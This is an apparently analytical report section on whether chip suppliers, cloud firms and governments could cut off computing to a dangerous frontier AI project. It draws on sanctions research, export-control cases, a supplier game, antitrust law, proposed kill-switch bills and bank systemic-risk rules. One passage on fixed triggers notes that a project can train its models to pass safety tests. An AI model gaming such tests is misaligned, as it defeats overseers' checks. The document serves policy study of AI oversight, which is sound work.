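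The market plunge after the election could influence the winners in either direction. Members of Congress may take it as a warning about the cost of a crackdown. A governor has less reason to worry, because most of the shareholders live in other states or abroad, while the complaints about data centres come from the governor's own voters. A state that paused new data centres would lose construction jobs and local taxes, but it would bear only a small part of the national loss.

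That makes a governor more willing to act than a national government, but less able to stop a particular project. Developers could build in another state, and they would keep their existing chips during a pause on construction. Governors would also mostly be responding to power bills and land use, so a developer might win their support by paying for its own power plants and compensating its neighbours, without making its models any safer.

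## What past supply cutoffs cost those who imposed them

Governments have cut off trade with each other hundreds of times, and these cases give some evidence on whether the cost of a cutoff deters those who could impose it. Researchers mostly study them as economic sanctions, in which one government (the sender) restricts trade, aid or finance to make another country (the target) change its policy. Sanctions are broader than supply cutoffs because they include import bans and aid cuts. The sender also usually wants a concession, while someone who cut off a dangerous AI project might just want it to stop.

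### What the sanctions data show about cost

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) covers 174 sanctions episodes from 1914 to 2000. It rates each outcome from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplies the two ratings. A score of 9 or more counts as a success. Because some episodes had several targets or phases, there are 204 outcomes, about a third of which were successes.

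They rate the sender's cost on a separate scale, where 1 is a net gain, 2 is little effect, 3 is a modest loss and 4 is a major loss. Each score is a judgement about the case as a whole. Many cases score 1 because the sender was cutting aid, which saved it money. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 also scores 1, because it raised the price of the oil the exporters still sold.

Excluding cases where the sender wanted only a modest change of policy, just six episodes score 4, meaning a major loss to the sender. They are Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War, the Allied sanctions on Germany and Japan in the Second, the Arab League's boycott of Israel, the Soviet Union's break with China in 1960, Indonesia's confrontation with Malaysia in 1963, and the embargo on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Governments do sometimes accept major losses, but all of these cases except the Soviet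 break were part of a conflict that involved fighting.

A second collection, the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset, also includes threats that nobody carried out. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a version with 1,412 cases. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 and only made threats in the other 567. Coders read a summary of each case and rated the sender's cost as minor, major or severe, adding a dollar estimate if they could. The success rate is 27% if success means the target gave in at least partly, and 41% if negotiated settlements also count.

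Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, used an earlier version of TIES with 888 cases to study what makes sanctions succeed. Previous studies disagreed on whether a high cost to the sender helped, hurt or made no difference. Bapat and colleagues suspected that the answer depended on which other influences each study had included, so they ran a regression for every combination of 18 possible influences, 262,143 in all. A high cost to the target raised the chance of success in every regression that included it. The sender's cost had no systematic effect, and its estimated effect was positive about as often as negative.

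In *Talking to the Hand*, Morgan and Kobayashi (2021) followed 625 threats through each stage. Targets gave in to 134 of them. Senders carried out 285 of the other 491 and didn't carry out 206, though some of those disputes ended in a settlement.

In the simplest version of Morgan and Kobayashi's model, about 23% of threats in disputes outside international security work if the sender's expected cost is minor, but only 8% work if it is major or severe. Targets may suspect that senders are bluffing when a threat would be expensive to carry out. But the difference wasn't statistically significant once Morgan and Kobayashi controlled for trade, alliances, types of government and how clear the demand was, so it could be due to chance.

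They didn't directly test whether senders are less likely to carry out an expensive threat, which is the question that matters most for the erosion claim. Their closest result involves a control variable, the sender's trade with the target as a share of the sender's economy. Senders that traded more with the target were less likely to carry out a threat that had failed, but the estimate was too uncertain to be good evidence.

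### The cutoffs nobody tried

These weak results don't show that cost is unimportant, because the datasets include only cases in which somebody at least made a threat. Suppose a government has 100 disputes with its trading partners, and a cutoff would be cheap in 50 of them and ruinous in the other 50. The government makes a threat in all the cheap cases, but in only five of the ruinous ones, where it cares enough to accept the loss. If 40% of the threats in each group work, a researcher studying the 55 threats would find that cost makes no difference to success, even though cost deterred the government from making a threat in the other 45 disputes.

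Successful threats are also easy to miss, because no cutoff follows them. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, looked for them in 195 American disputes over trade, labour standards and the environment, where official procedures make threats public. The United States never imposed sanctions in 69% of these disputes. It won significant concessions in 67% of the disputes without sanctions, compared with 42% of those in which it imposed them. A list of imposed sanctions would omit 90 of the 115 disputes in which it won significant concessions.

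Even this method misses some leverage. Drezner points out that a target may behave well to avoid provoking a threat, and that a sender may privately drop a plan it expects to fail. If an AI project accepted safety tests because it knew its chip supplier would insist on them, the supplier would have leverage, but researchers would have no threat to record.

The game-theory model that Morgan and Kobayashi tested has a similar gap. It leaves out senders that would always rather back down than impose sanctions, because everyone in the model knows who they are and ignores them. A cloud company that would go bankrupt without its largest customer is one example.

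Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, argued that governments consider future conflicts as well as short-run costs when deciding whether to impose sanctions. A government that expects many more disputes with the target is more willing to use costly sanctions. But the target is then less willing to concede, since giving in would weaken it in the next dispute, and the result may be a long deadlock. Similarly, a government that came to see an AI project as a future adversary might accept a much larger loss to stop it, but find that threats alone no longer worked.

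Both collections end before the cutoffs that most resemble withholding chips from an AI project. Company accounts for those later cutoffs also show how quickly the supplier replaced its lost sales, which a rating of "major" or "minor" can't show.

### TSMC and Huawei

In May 2020, the US Commerce Department began requiring foreign factories that used American equipment to get a licence before making chips designed by Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. TSMC, which relied on such equipment, stopped taking new orders from Huawei and made its last deliveries in September. TSMC's second-largest customer, which analysts identify as Huawei, provided 14% of its revenue in 2019.

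When TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, it replaced the lost sales almost at once. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2020, its revenue from Chinese customers fell by roughly $1.9 billion, from about 22% of its total revenue to 6%. Its total revenue still rose, from $12.1 billion to $12.7 billion, because Apple and other customers wanted the capacity. People were buying computers to work from home, and a worldwide chip shortage was beginning. With its most advanced factories nearly full, TSMC might have had to turn some of those customers away if it had kept Huawei.

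The American government gave up almost nothing. Some American companies lost revenue from Huawei, and the Commerce Department softened the policy for a few of them. In November 2020 it let Qualcomm sell Huawei chips for older 4G phones, but it withdrew that permission in 2024. It didn't relax the ban on advanced chips made by TSMC. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, partly because it had sold its budget phone brand. In August 2023, however, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by the Chinese company SMIC, so the cutoff gave the United States about three years before Huawei had a partial substitute.

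### American AI chips for China

The limits on AI chips for China put more of the supplier Nvidia's business at risk, and the government changed them repeatedly. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips. Nvidia designed slower versions just below the limits. Its sales to China dropped from about $7.1 billion in fiscal 2022 to $5.8 billion in fiscal 2023, then rose to $17.1 billion in fiscal 2025. China's share of its revenue still fell from 26% to 13% over those three years, because sales elsewhere grew faster.

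The Commerce Department banned the slower versions too in October 2023. China and a few other restricted countries had been providing 20% to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, or around $3 billion a quarter. In the next quarter, China's share fell to about 5%, but Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $14.5 billion to $18.4 billion because, as with TSMC, other buyers were waiting.

Nvidia still wanted the Chinese market, because selling there too would have earned it even more, and because a Chinese rival might grow up in its absence. In April 2025, Commerce restricted the H20, Nvidia's replacement chip for China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied hard. The government gave way in July. The following month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from the Chinese sales it allowed. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the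 much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25%.

The payments changed the government's incentives. Suppose Nvidia can sell $10 billion of chips either to China or to other waiting buyers. Without a revenue share, Nvidia pays about the same tax either way, so blocking the sale to China costs the government nothing. With a 25% share, blocking it costs the government $2.5 billion.

That is very little for a government that spends about $7 trillion a year, so the money probably wasn't the main reason for reopening the trade, though it made the change easier to present as a good deal for taxpayers. Officials argued that selling China older chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the H20 permissions to talks over rare earths. Nvidia's lobbying mattered too. The Chinese government then discouraged its companies from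 buying the H20.

In November 2026 the American government tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips in other countries' data centres, which the earlier rules didn't clearly forbid. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule requires a licence for chips that a supplier knows will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, far fewer than a frontier training cluster uses. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence.

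The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for companies based in the United States. It formally repealed most of the Biden administration's plan to ration chips worldwide. According to Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce that plan, after protests from industry and allied governments. Opposition from those who expected to lose from it probably helped stop the plan before anyone enforced it.

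Cloud companies outside China will bear much of the immediate loss from the new rule. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled in just over two weeks. In the current shortage, the cloud companies may be able to rent much of that capacity to others. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which suggests that the pressure for it came from outside the department that usually deals with exporters.

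### Russian gas

Russia had much more to lose from cutting off Europe. In 2021 the European Union bought about 140 billion cubic metres of Russian gas by pipeline, roughly three-quarters of what state-controlled Gazprom exported outside the former Soviet Union. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia demanded payment in roubles and cut off Poland and Bulgaria when they refused. It then reduced deliveries to Germany in stages, blaming faulty turbines, and stopped them at the start of September. Later that month, explosions wrecked most of the Nord Stream pipelines that had carried the gas.

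The cutoff was profitable at first, because when a supplier this large withholds part of its output, the price of the rest rises. If the price quadruples while sales fall by 60%, for example, revenue rises by 60%. Gazprom reported a record profit for the first half of 2022. But Europe imported liquefied gas by ship, used less energy and spent hundreds of billions of euros helping households and businesses with their bills. Prices then fell, and in 2023 Gazprom reported a loss of 629 billion roubles (about $7 billion), its first annual loss in more than 20 years.

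Gazprom couldn't sell the gas meant for Europe to anyone else. Its deliveries to China through the Power of Siberia pipeline grew by about 12 billion cubic metres between 2021 and 2023, while its deliveries to the EU fell by about 115 billion. The extra gas sent to China wasn't diverted from Europe either, because that pipeline draws on different fields in eastern Siberia. Russia had built the western fields and pipelines for European customers, much as a company might build a gas plant beside a single data centre.

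Russia didn't get what it wanted. European governments kept supporting Ukraine and later passed a law to end imports of Russian gas by late 2027. Russia didn't restore the old trade despite the losses, perhaps partly because the explosions and the European response had made those losses hard to reverse. Its leaders also evidently valued the war in Ukraine more than Gazprom's profits, which fits both Drezner's argument about expected conflict and the wartime cases in the Hufbauer collection.

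### Rare earths

China's rare-earth controls cost it far less. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into powerful magnets for cars, wind turbines and weapons. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it began requiring licences to export seven of these metals and the magnets made from them.

China's exports of rare earths and magnets were worth about $3.4 billion in 2024, or roughly 0.1% of its total exports. Magnet exports in May 2025 were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. At the 2024 rate, that drop would have cost exporters around $180 million in sales that month. As with gallium, a shortage of a cheap input can stop production of something expensive. The magnet shortage forced Ford to close a Chicago factory for a week.

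The United States soon made concessions. In July 2025 it lifted a ban on selling chip-design software to China that it had imposed weeks before. In October China announced much broader controls, covering five more metals and some foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. China suspended these controls for a year after Trump met President Xi Jinping, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the listed companies.

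China can still threaten to restrict exports. On 9 November 2026 it extended its suspension of new rare earth controls by only two months, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. The export licence requirements from April 2025 remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China has also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until late January 2027, though the ban still applies to military users, according to the state-run Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

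China may still eventually lose customers, and with them much of its leverage, because these controls give other countries a reason to pay for their own mines and refineries. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in the American producer MP Materials and guarantee it a minimum price. But the concessions came within months, and a new supply chain takes years to build.

### Who paid, and whether they kept going

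| Cutoff | Business at stake | How much the supplier replaced | Who paid on the withholder's side | What happened to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC and Huawei | 14% of TSMC's revenue | All of it, within a quarter | TSMC, briefly, and some American suppliers | Held for advanced chips |
| AI chips for China | 20–25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue | All of it, within a quarter of the 2023 ban | Nvidia and, later, cloud companies | Loosened in 2025, tightened in 2026 |
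| Russian gas | About three-quarters of Gazprom's main exports | Almost none | Gazprom and the Russian state | Held, but failed to change European policy |
| Rare earths | About 0.1% of China's exports | Little at first | Chinese exporters | Partly suspended after American concessions |

The share of a supplier's business at stake was a poor predictor of its losses. Nvidia had a larger share at risk in 2023 than TSMC did in 2020, and both kept growing despite the cutoffs because they had other buyers. Gazprom, however, couldn't replace the customers it lost. An AI chip maker could be in either position, depending on whether the cutoff came during a shortage or a glut.

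How much a cutoff cost the withholder is an even worse guide to whether it persisted. Russia lost the most and kept going, while the United States reopened a trade that Nvidia had done very well without. A company that can absorb a loss may still try to avoid it. Nvidia would have liked the extra sales, and it had the money and access to ask for them.

Cost seems to have affected how much each government withheld more than whether it acted. The United States let Qualcomm sell older phone chips and Nvidia sell weaker AI chips. China suspended its ban on some metals for civilian buyers but kept it for the American military. Russia kept selling Europe liquefied gas. A government under pressure from suppliers might similarly let a frontier AI project keep buying older chips. The suppliers and the project would both lose less, but the cutoff would remove less of the risk.

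In none of these cases did a private company decide on its own to give up a valuable customer. TSMC and Nvidia followed American orders, the Russian state controls Gazprom, and Chinese exporters had to get licences. The cases show that governments will impose cutoffs that companies wouldn't choose, especially if the companies pay for them. They are much weaker evidence about whether a cloud company would cut off a customer voluntarily.

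These cutoffs are least useful as a guide to AI when the withholder uses what the target makes. TSMC didn't need Huawei's phones to run its factories, and Russia received money for its gas. The value of the lost services, *V* in the decision rule, was close to zero in each case, so these cutoffs mainly show the effects of lost sales and politics. Chinese AI developers are the closest to an exception, because some American companies use their open-weight models, but a cutoff wouldn't take those models away.

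Russian officials could at least estimate how much gas revenue they would lose in 2023, but a government cutting off a leading AI project would have to guess the value of models that nobody had built yet. The project may provide its chip maker's programming tools and its government's cyber defence, and both may improve greatly within a year.

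## Why suppliers and states find it hard to withhold together

In most past cutoffs, one government gave orders to companies under its authority. A leading AI project buys from several companies in several countries, so stopping it may take refusals from all of them. Each company loses money by refusing and would rather leave refusing to the others.

### A game with three suppliers

Suppose three cloud companies serve one project, and any of them has enough computers to serve it alone. Serving the project brings in $12 billion of profit a year that the companies couldn't earn elsewhere, and those that keep selling share it equally. If the project continues, each company also expects to lose *H* from the harm it might cause (*q* × *e* × *D* in the rule for a single withholder). If all three refuse to sell, the project stops and each company gets zero.

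The table shows what one company gets, in billions of dollars, depending on what the other two do. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Others refusing | Sell, *H* = 8 | Refuse, *H* = 8 | Sell, *H* = 15 | Refuse, *H* = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | −8 | −11 | −15 |
| One | −2 | −8 | −9 | −15 |
| Both | 4 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

When *H* is $8 billion, each company loses $4 billion if they all sell and nothing if they all refuse. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because they would all prefer that everyone refuse, but each does better by selling no matter what the others do.

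When *H* is $15 billion, a joint refusal is stable, meaning no company gains by changing only its own choice. But all three selling is also stable, because a lone refusal costs $4 billion and stops nothing. A company that expects the other two to act alike will refuse only if it is more than 57% sure that they will too.

When *n* equal suppliers share a total profit of *P*, they all prefer refusing together to selling together if *H* is above *P*/*n*. But the refusal is stable only if *H* is at least *P*, because a supplier that sells while the others refuse gets all the project's business. If *P* is $12 billion, three suppliers want to refuse together but can't trust each other to do it when *H* is between $4 billion and $12 billion. With six suppliers, that range starts at $2 billion.

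Fewer refusals may be enough. If each company has room for only half of the project's work, and half isn't enough to train the dangerous model, two refusals will stop it. If each company supplies a different part that nobody else makes, one refusal will. (In that case, assume that the other two keep their $4 billion by supplying the project's existing models.)

| Refusals needed | Refusal is stable if *H* is at least | Stable outcomes when *H* = 8 |
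|---|---|---|
| Three | $12 billion | All sell |
| Two | $6 billion | Two refuse, or all sell |
| One | $4 billion | One refuses |

If one or two refusals are enough to prevent the harm, a company does best by selling while others refuse, since it keeps its profit and still avoids the harm. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for others to refuse. If only one supplier is irreplaceable, it can't rely on others to refuse, but it bears the whole cost of protecting everyone.

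Companies that deal with each other every year can punish one that breaks a joint refusal by resuming their own sales. When *H* is $8 billion, the company that broke the refusal would gain $4 billion in the first year and lose $4 billion every year after that. By the third year it would be worse off than if it had kept refusing. But the project may need only one year of computing to finish the model the companies feared.

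### How many real suppliers would have to refuse

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX would probably all have to refuse to supply Anthropic to cut off its computing, since its software runs on several families of chip. During the current shortage, fewer refusals may be enough. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, describes chip production as a binding constraint, so the remaining suppliers might have no spare computers. But a rich project can outbid smaller customers, and Anthropic already pays high prices for short-term computing.

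ASML or TSMC could withhold supply on its own, but neither can easily single out one AI developer, so each would lose far more than that developer's business.

Suppliers also disagree about the danger. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX publicly agreed. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier, which Parekh (2026) recounts with approval in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Google and SpaceX supply Anthropic, so some suppliers are at least willing to discuss limits. But a plan that needs Nvidia's voluntary help would fail if Huang thought *H* was close to zero.

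### How the Netherlands and Japan joined American controls

Governments have faced a similar problem with chipmaking equipment, most of which comes from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. In October 2022 the United States restricted its companies' sales of advanced equipment to China without waiting for its allies. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes many of the same kinds of machine as the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research, so it could have taken some of their Chinese customers.

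The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an agreement in January 2023 but didn't publish its terms. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment that July. In September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, which are a generation older than its EUV machines. The Dutch government had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, after American officials lobbied it and reportedly gave the prime minister, Mark Rutte, an intelligence report on what China might gain from them.

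The Dutch trade minister justified the 2023 rules by the risk of military use, the danger of long-term dependence on other countries and the need to protect Dutch technological leadership. Those reasons may have been sincere, but the United States had also made it easier to agree by restricting its own companies first, so its allies didn't have to worry about losing Chinese customers to them. It was also harder to refuse because ASML's machines contain American parts, which gave the United States a legal basis for restricting their sale itself. In December 2024 the United States extended its rules to some foreign-made equipment but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls.

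Joining the controls also cost little in lost sales at first. ASML had about €40 billion of unfilled orders at the end of 2022 and said it didn't expect the Dutch rules to affect its forecasts materially. It could still sell older machines to China, whose share of its machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. The controls' narrow scope and late start made them easier for the allies to accept, but gave Chinese factories time to stock up. The allies also risked retaliation, as China announced licence requirements for gallium exports three days after the Dutch government published its rules.

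An ally that joins also has to trust Washington to keep American controls in place. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent American policy inconsistent and warns that each change disrupts planning in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. If the Netherlands gives up sales and the United States then reopens the trade, ASML will have lost customers for little benefit.

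The same methods might work against a dangerous project in a rival country, or one the United States wanted to stop, but they would work badly against an American project that Washington wanted to protect. The Dutch government would then have to act despite American pressure, and Washington could use the American parts in ASML's machines to punish it.

### Competition law

The three cloud companies could resolve their dilemma with a contract that fined any of them that kept selling, but American competition law makes such a contract risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements, but they usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, whatever the reasons. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a joint pause by AI developers could fall into this category.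 The commitments, checks and penalties that would make the pause work would also help prove an illegal agreement.

Safety may not be a defence for suppliers accused of breaking antitrust law by withholding together. A group of engineers once told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing this.

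He discusses developers, but suppliers that agreed not to serve a customer would probably have similar trouble. Lawyers call this a group boycott, and courts have condemned some boycotts without considering the reasons for them. A supplier that refuses on its own takes much less legal risk, but its refusal achieves nothing if the others can replace it.

Subscribers have already sued over the September discussions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, and conceded that some of this would be "legally challenging". Six days later, on 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic,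 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the subscribers don't object to each company slowing down by itself.

The complaint relies heavily on public statements, so the plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. But a company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage, and even a weak case may discourage others from talking.

Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that safety work needn't wait for one (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Some senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). But the Trump administration accused the companies of trying to protect themselves from competition (Law360,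 *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao also call the request a ruse (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026).

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from the competition agencies would be enough. One pointed out that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Several suggested that the Justice Department could review particular plans in advance and announce whether it would challenge them.

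That would probably help companies share test results, but it would do less for a joint refusal to supply. State attorneys general, private plaintiffs and foreign authorities could still sue. Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop at specified capability levels, because companies that obey a legal order aren't conspiring. A similar law for suppliers would also solve the dilemma. In the game with *H* at $8 billion, a fine of more than $6 billion for selling makes refusal each company's best choice, whatever the others do.

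### Triggers fixed in advance

Schelling's argument suggests that a law or contract that stops supplies automatically after a failed safety test would make the threat to withhold them more credible. But somebody still has to judge whether the project has failed, and the project can train its models to pass the test. If the supplier and the project would both rather continue, they can also agree to change a contract, unless a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, has to approve the change.

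Four proposals in Congress would let the government halt a model in some circumstances. None is law, and any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

| Proposal | Power to halt a model | Limits on capability growth |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Commerce could block releases and issue emergency halting orders | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before release | No |
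| FRONTIER Act | Government could block dangerous models | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies | No |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the first three. It would let a government testing centre limit how fast capabilities grow, or limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". If the centre used that power to cap computing, it would come close to a partial cutoff without suppliers having to agree. The other three proposals mainly restrict models that already exist. The emergency halting power, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) as limited to "serious and immediate danger", would start almost immediately. Most of the draft's other measures would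 take 18 months, long enough for a fast-moving project to get well past the level that worried Congress. The draft has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the bill would let a judge block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. These thresholds are low for a catastrophe, but "imminent" could be very hard to prove. A 1% chance of a $10 trillion harm is an expected loss of $100 billion, yet a judge might not call it imminent. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make dangerous models harder to block than they are now.

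### Smaller steps and smaller losses

A withholder can start with a partial limit. The $40 billion supplier discussed earlier, which could resell only 30% of its chips, had a break-even probability of 15% for a full cutoff. If it refused only the project's additional orders, it might lose $6 billion instead of $30 billion and remove a fifth of the risk instead of half. Its break-even probability would fall to 7.5%, so it could justify acting on weaker evidence.

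A partial limit warns the project that worse may follow, which gives it time to stockpile chips and find other suppliers. The project can also move its existing computers from serving customers to training. Limits on the model itself have less of this problem. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut [their models] down" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). However, the government would depend on the developer to obey.

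In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports legal speed limits but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A speed limit costs suppliers less than a pause, but it may reduce the risk too little if the next model is already dangerous.

Customers can make a full cutoff less disruptive by using several developers, as the Pentagon now intends to do. This helps most when one developer is dangerous and the others aren't. If all of them are approaching the same dangerous capability, the substitutes would have to stop too. A plan prepared in advance, like those banks must have, could also keep the developer's existing services running.

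Governments can also compensate suppliers for refusing to sell. In the game with *H* at $8 billion, paying each company more than $6 billion to refuse has the same effect as the fine, but it costs the government more than $18 billion, while a fine costs little if everyone obeys. Compensation may still be easier to pass, because suppliers would lobby against it less. It could be very expensive when the buyer is large. On the earlier estimate, refusing a developer with a quarter of demand for its chips would lose Nvidia $85 billion of sales a year, or about $64 billion after production costs. A supplier that expected compensation would also have less reason to avoid depending on a single risky customer.

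Sharing losses can help when one supplier would lose much more than the others. Suppose a cutoff needs all three suppliers and would cost them $9 billion, $2 billion and $1 billion, while each would avoid $8 billion of expected harm. The first supplier wouldn't take part. If they split the $12 billion loss equally, each would pay $4 billion and come out ahead. To arrange this privately, they would have to share commercial information and agree to refuse jointly, which again raises competition law problems. A government could instead collect the money through a levy on the whole industry, but companies that expected to lose little from the cutoff would oppose it.

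### Dismantling the chip supply chain

The AI safety researcher David Krueger proposed a much more drastic solution in April 2026. Governments would get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, under an international agreement with ways to check compliance. He thinks agreement between the United States and China might be enough to bring in other countries. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people to hand over chips, perhaps at well above the market price. They might also have to watch the industry's former experts, in case some started again in secret.

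The plan would largely remove the temptation to defect, because suppliers would have nothing to sell and rebuilding the factories would take years. It would also apply to every project, so no rival could take over the work. But the United States and China would first have to solve the same trust problem as the three cloud companies, with far more at stake. Krueger expects the plan to become less effective as chips spread and models improve, because a few missed chips could then be enough to build something dangerous.

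Krueger also argues that consumers would lose little apart from AI, because phones and laptops have hardly improved recently. The cost to everyone else would be enormous, since Nvidia alone is worth more than $5 trillion. Suppose the plan cost the world $8 trillion and removed 80% of the risk. It would break even against a $10 trillion harm only if that harm were otherwise certain, and against a $100 trillion harm if the probability were 10%. The plan therefore makes sense only to people who expect something close to the collapse or extinction of humanity, which Krueger considers a serious risk. He also fears that if governments wait, they will end up relying on mass surveillance or bombing data centres.

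## Bank and cloud rules for firms too important to fail, applied to AI

A government can more easily stop an important firm if it has already worked out how to keep the firm's essential services going. Bank regulators have been working on this since the 2008 financial crisis, and European and British regulators have begun applying similar ideas to the technology companies that banks rely on. These rules mostly deal with firms that fail by accident, but they give some idea of which preparations would make a deliberate cutoff less disruptive.

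### How regulators score a bank

Every November the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, lists the banks whose failure could damage the world economy. The latest list, published on 25 November, has 29 banks, the same number as last year, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026).

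The scoring method comes from the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* gives equal weight to five categories:

- Size covers the bank's loans, other assets and commitments.
- Cross-border activity covers what it lends and owes outside its home country.
- Interconnectedness covers its dealings with other financial firms and the securities it has issued.
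- Substitutability covers services that customers would struggle to replace, such as processing payments and looking after investments.
- Complexity covers privately traded derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities it holds to trade or sell.

Each category has between one and four indicators. On each indicator, a bank scores its share of the total for a sample of large banks:

$$\text{indicator score} = 10{,}000 \times \frac{\text{bank's amount}}{\text{total for all banks in the sample}}$$

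The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* puts the sample's total exposures at €112.3 trillion at the end of 2024, so a bank with €2.25 trillion would score 200 for size. The overall score is the average of the five category scores. A bank goes on the list if it scores at least 130, which corresponds to an average share of about 1.3%. Supervisors can also add a bank that scores less, but the Committee expects this to be rare.

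The Committee caps the substitutability score at 500 because that category was raising the scores of a few dominant payment and custody banks more than the Committee had intended. Suppose a bank scores 200 for size, 150 for cross-border activity, 180 for interconnectedness, 70 for complexity and 700 for substitutability. The cap lowers its overall score from 260 to 220.

A higher score means a larger capital surcharge. Capital is mostly money from shareholders and past profits, and it absorbs losses before depositors or lenders lose anything. The surcharge is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones.

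| Score | Capital surcharge | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

If the bank in the example had €800 billion of risk-weighted assets, it would need €8 billion of extra capital, or €12 billion without the cap. National authorities can demand more than these minimums, according to *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* (2026). Some banks temporarily change their balance sheets to lower their scores, a practice known as "window dressing" that the Basel Committee was still trying to stop in May 2026.

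The score reflects how much damage a bank's failure would do and, by design, excludes the likelihood of failure. A similar score for an AI developer would mostly measure *C* in the decision rule, the cost of stopping it, and wouldn't show whether the developer's models were dangerous.

### Loss-absorbing debt and resolution plans

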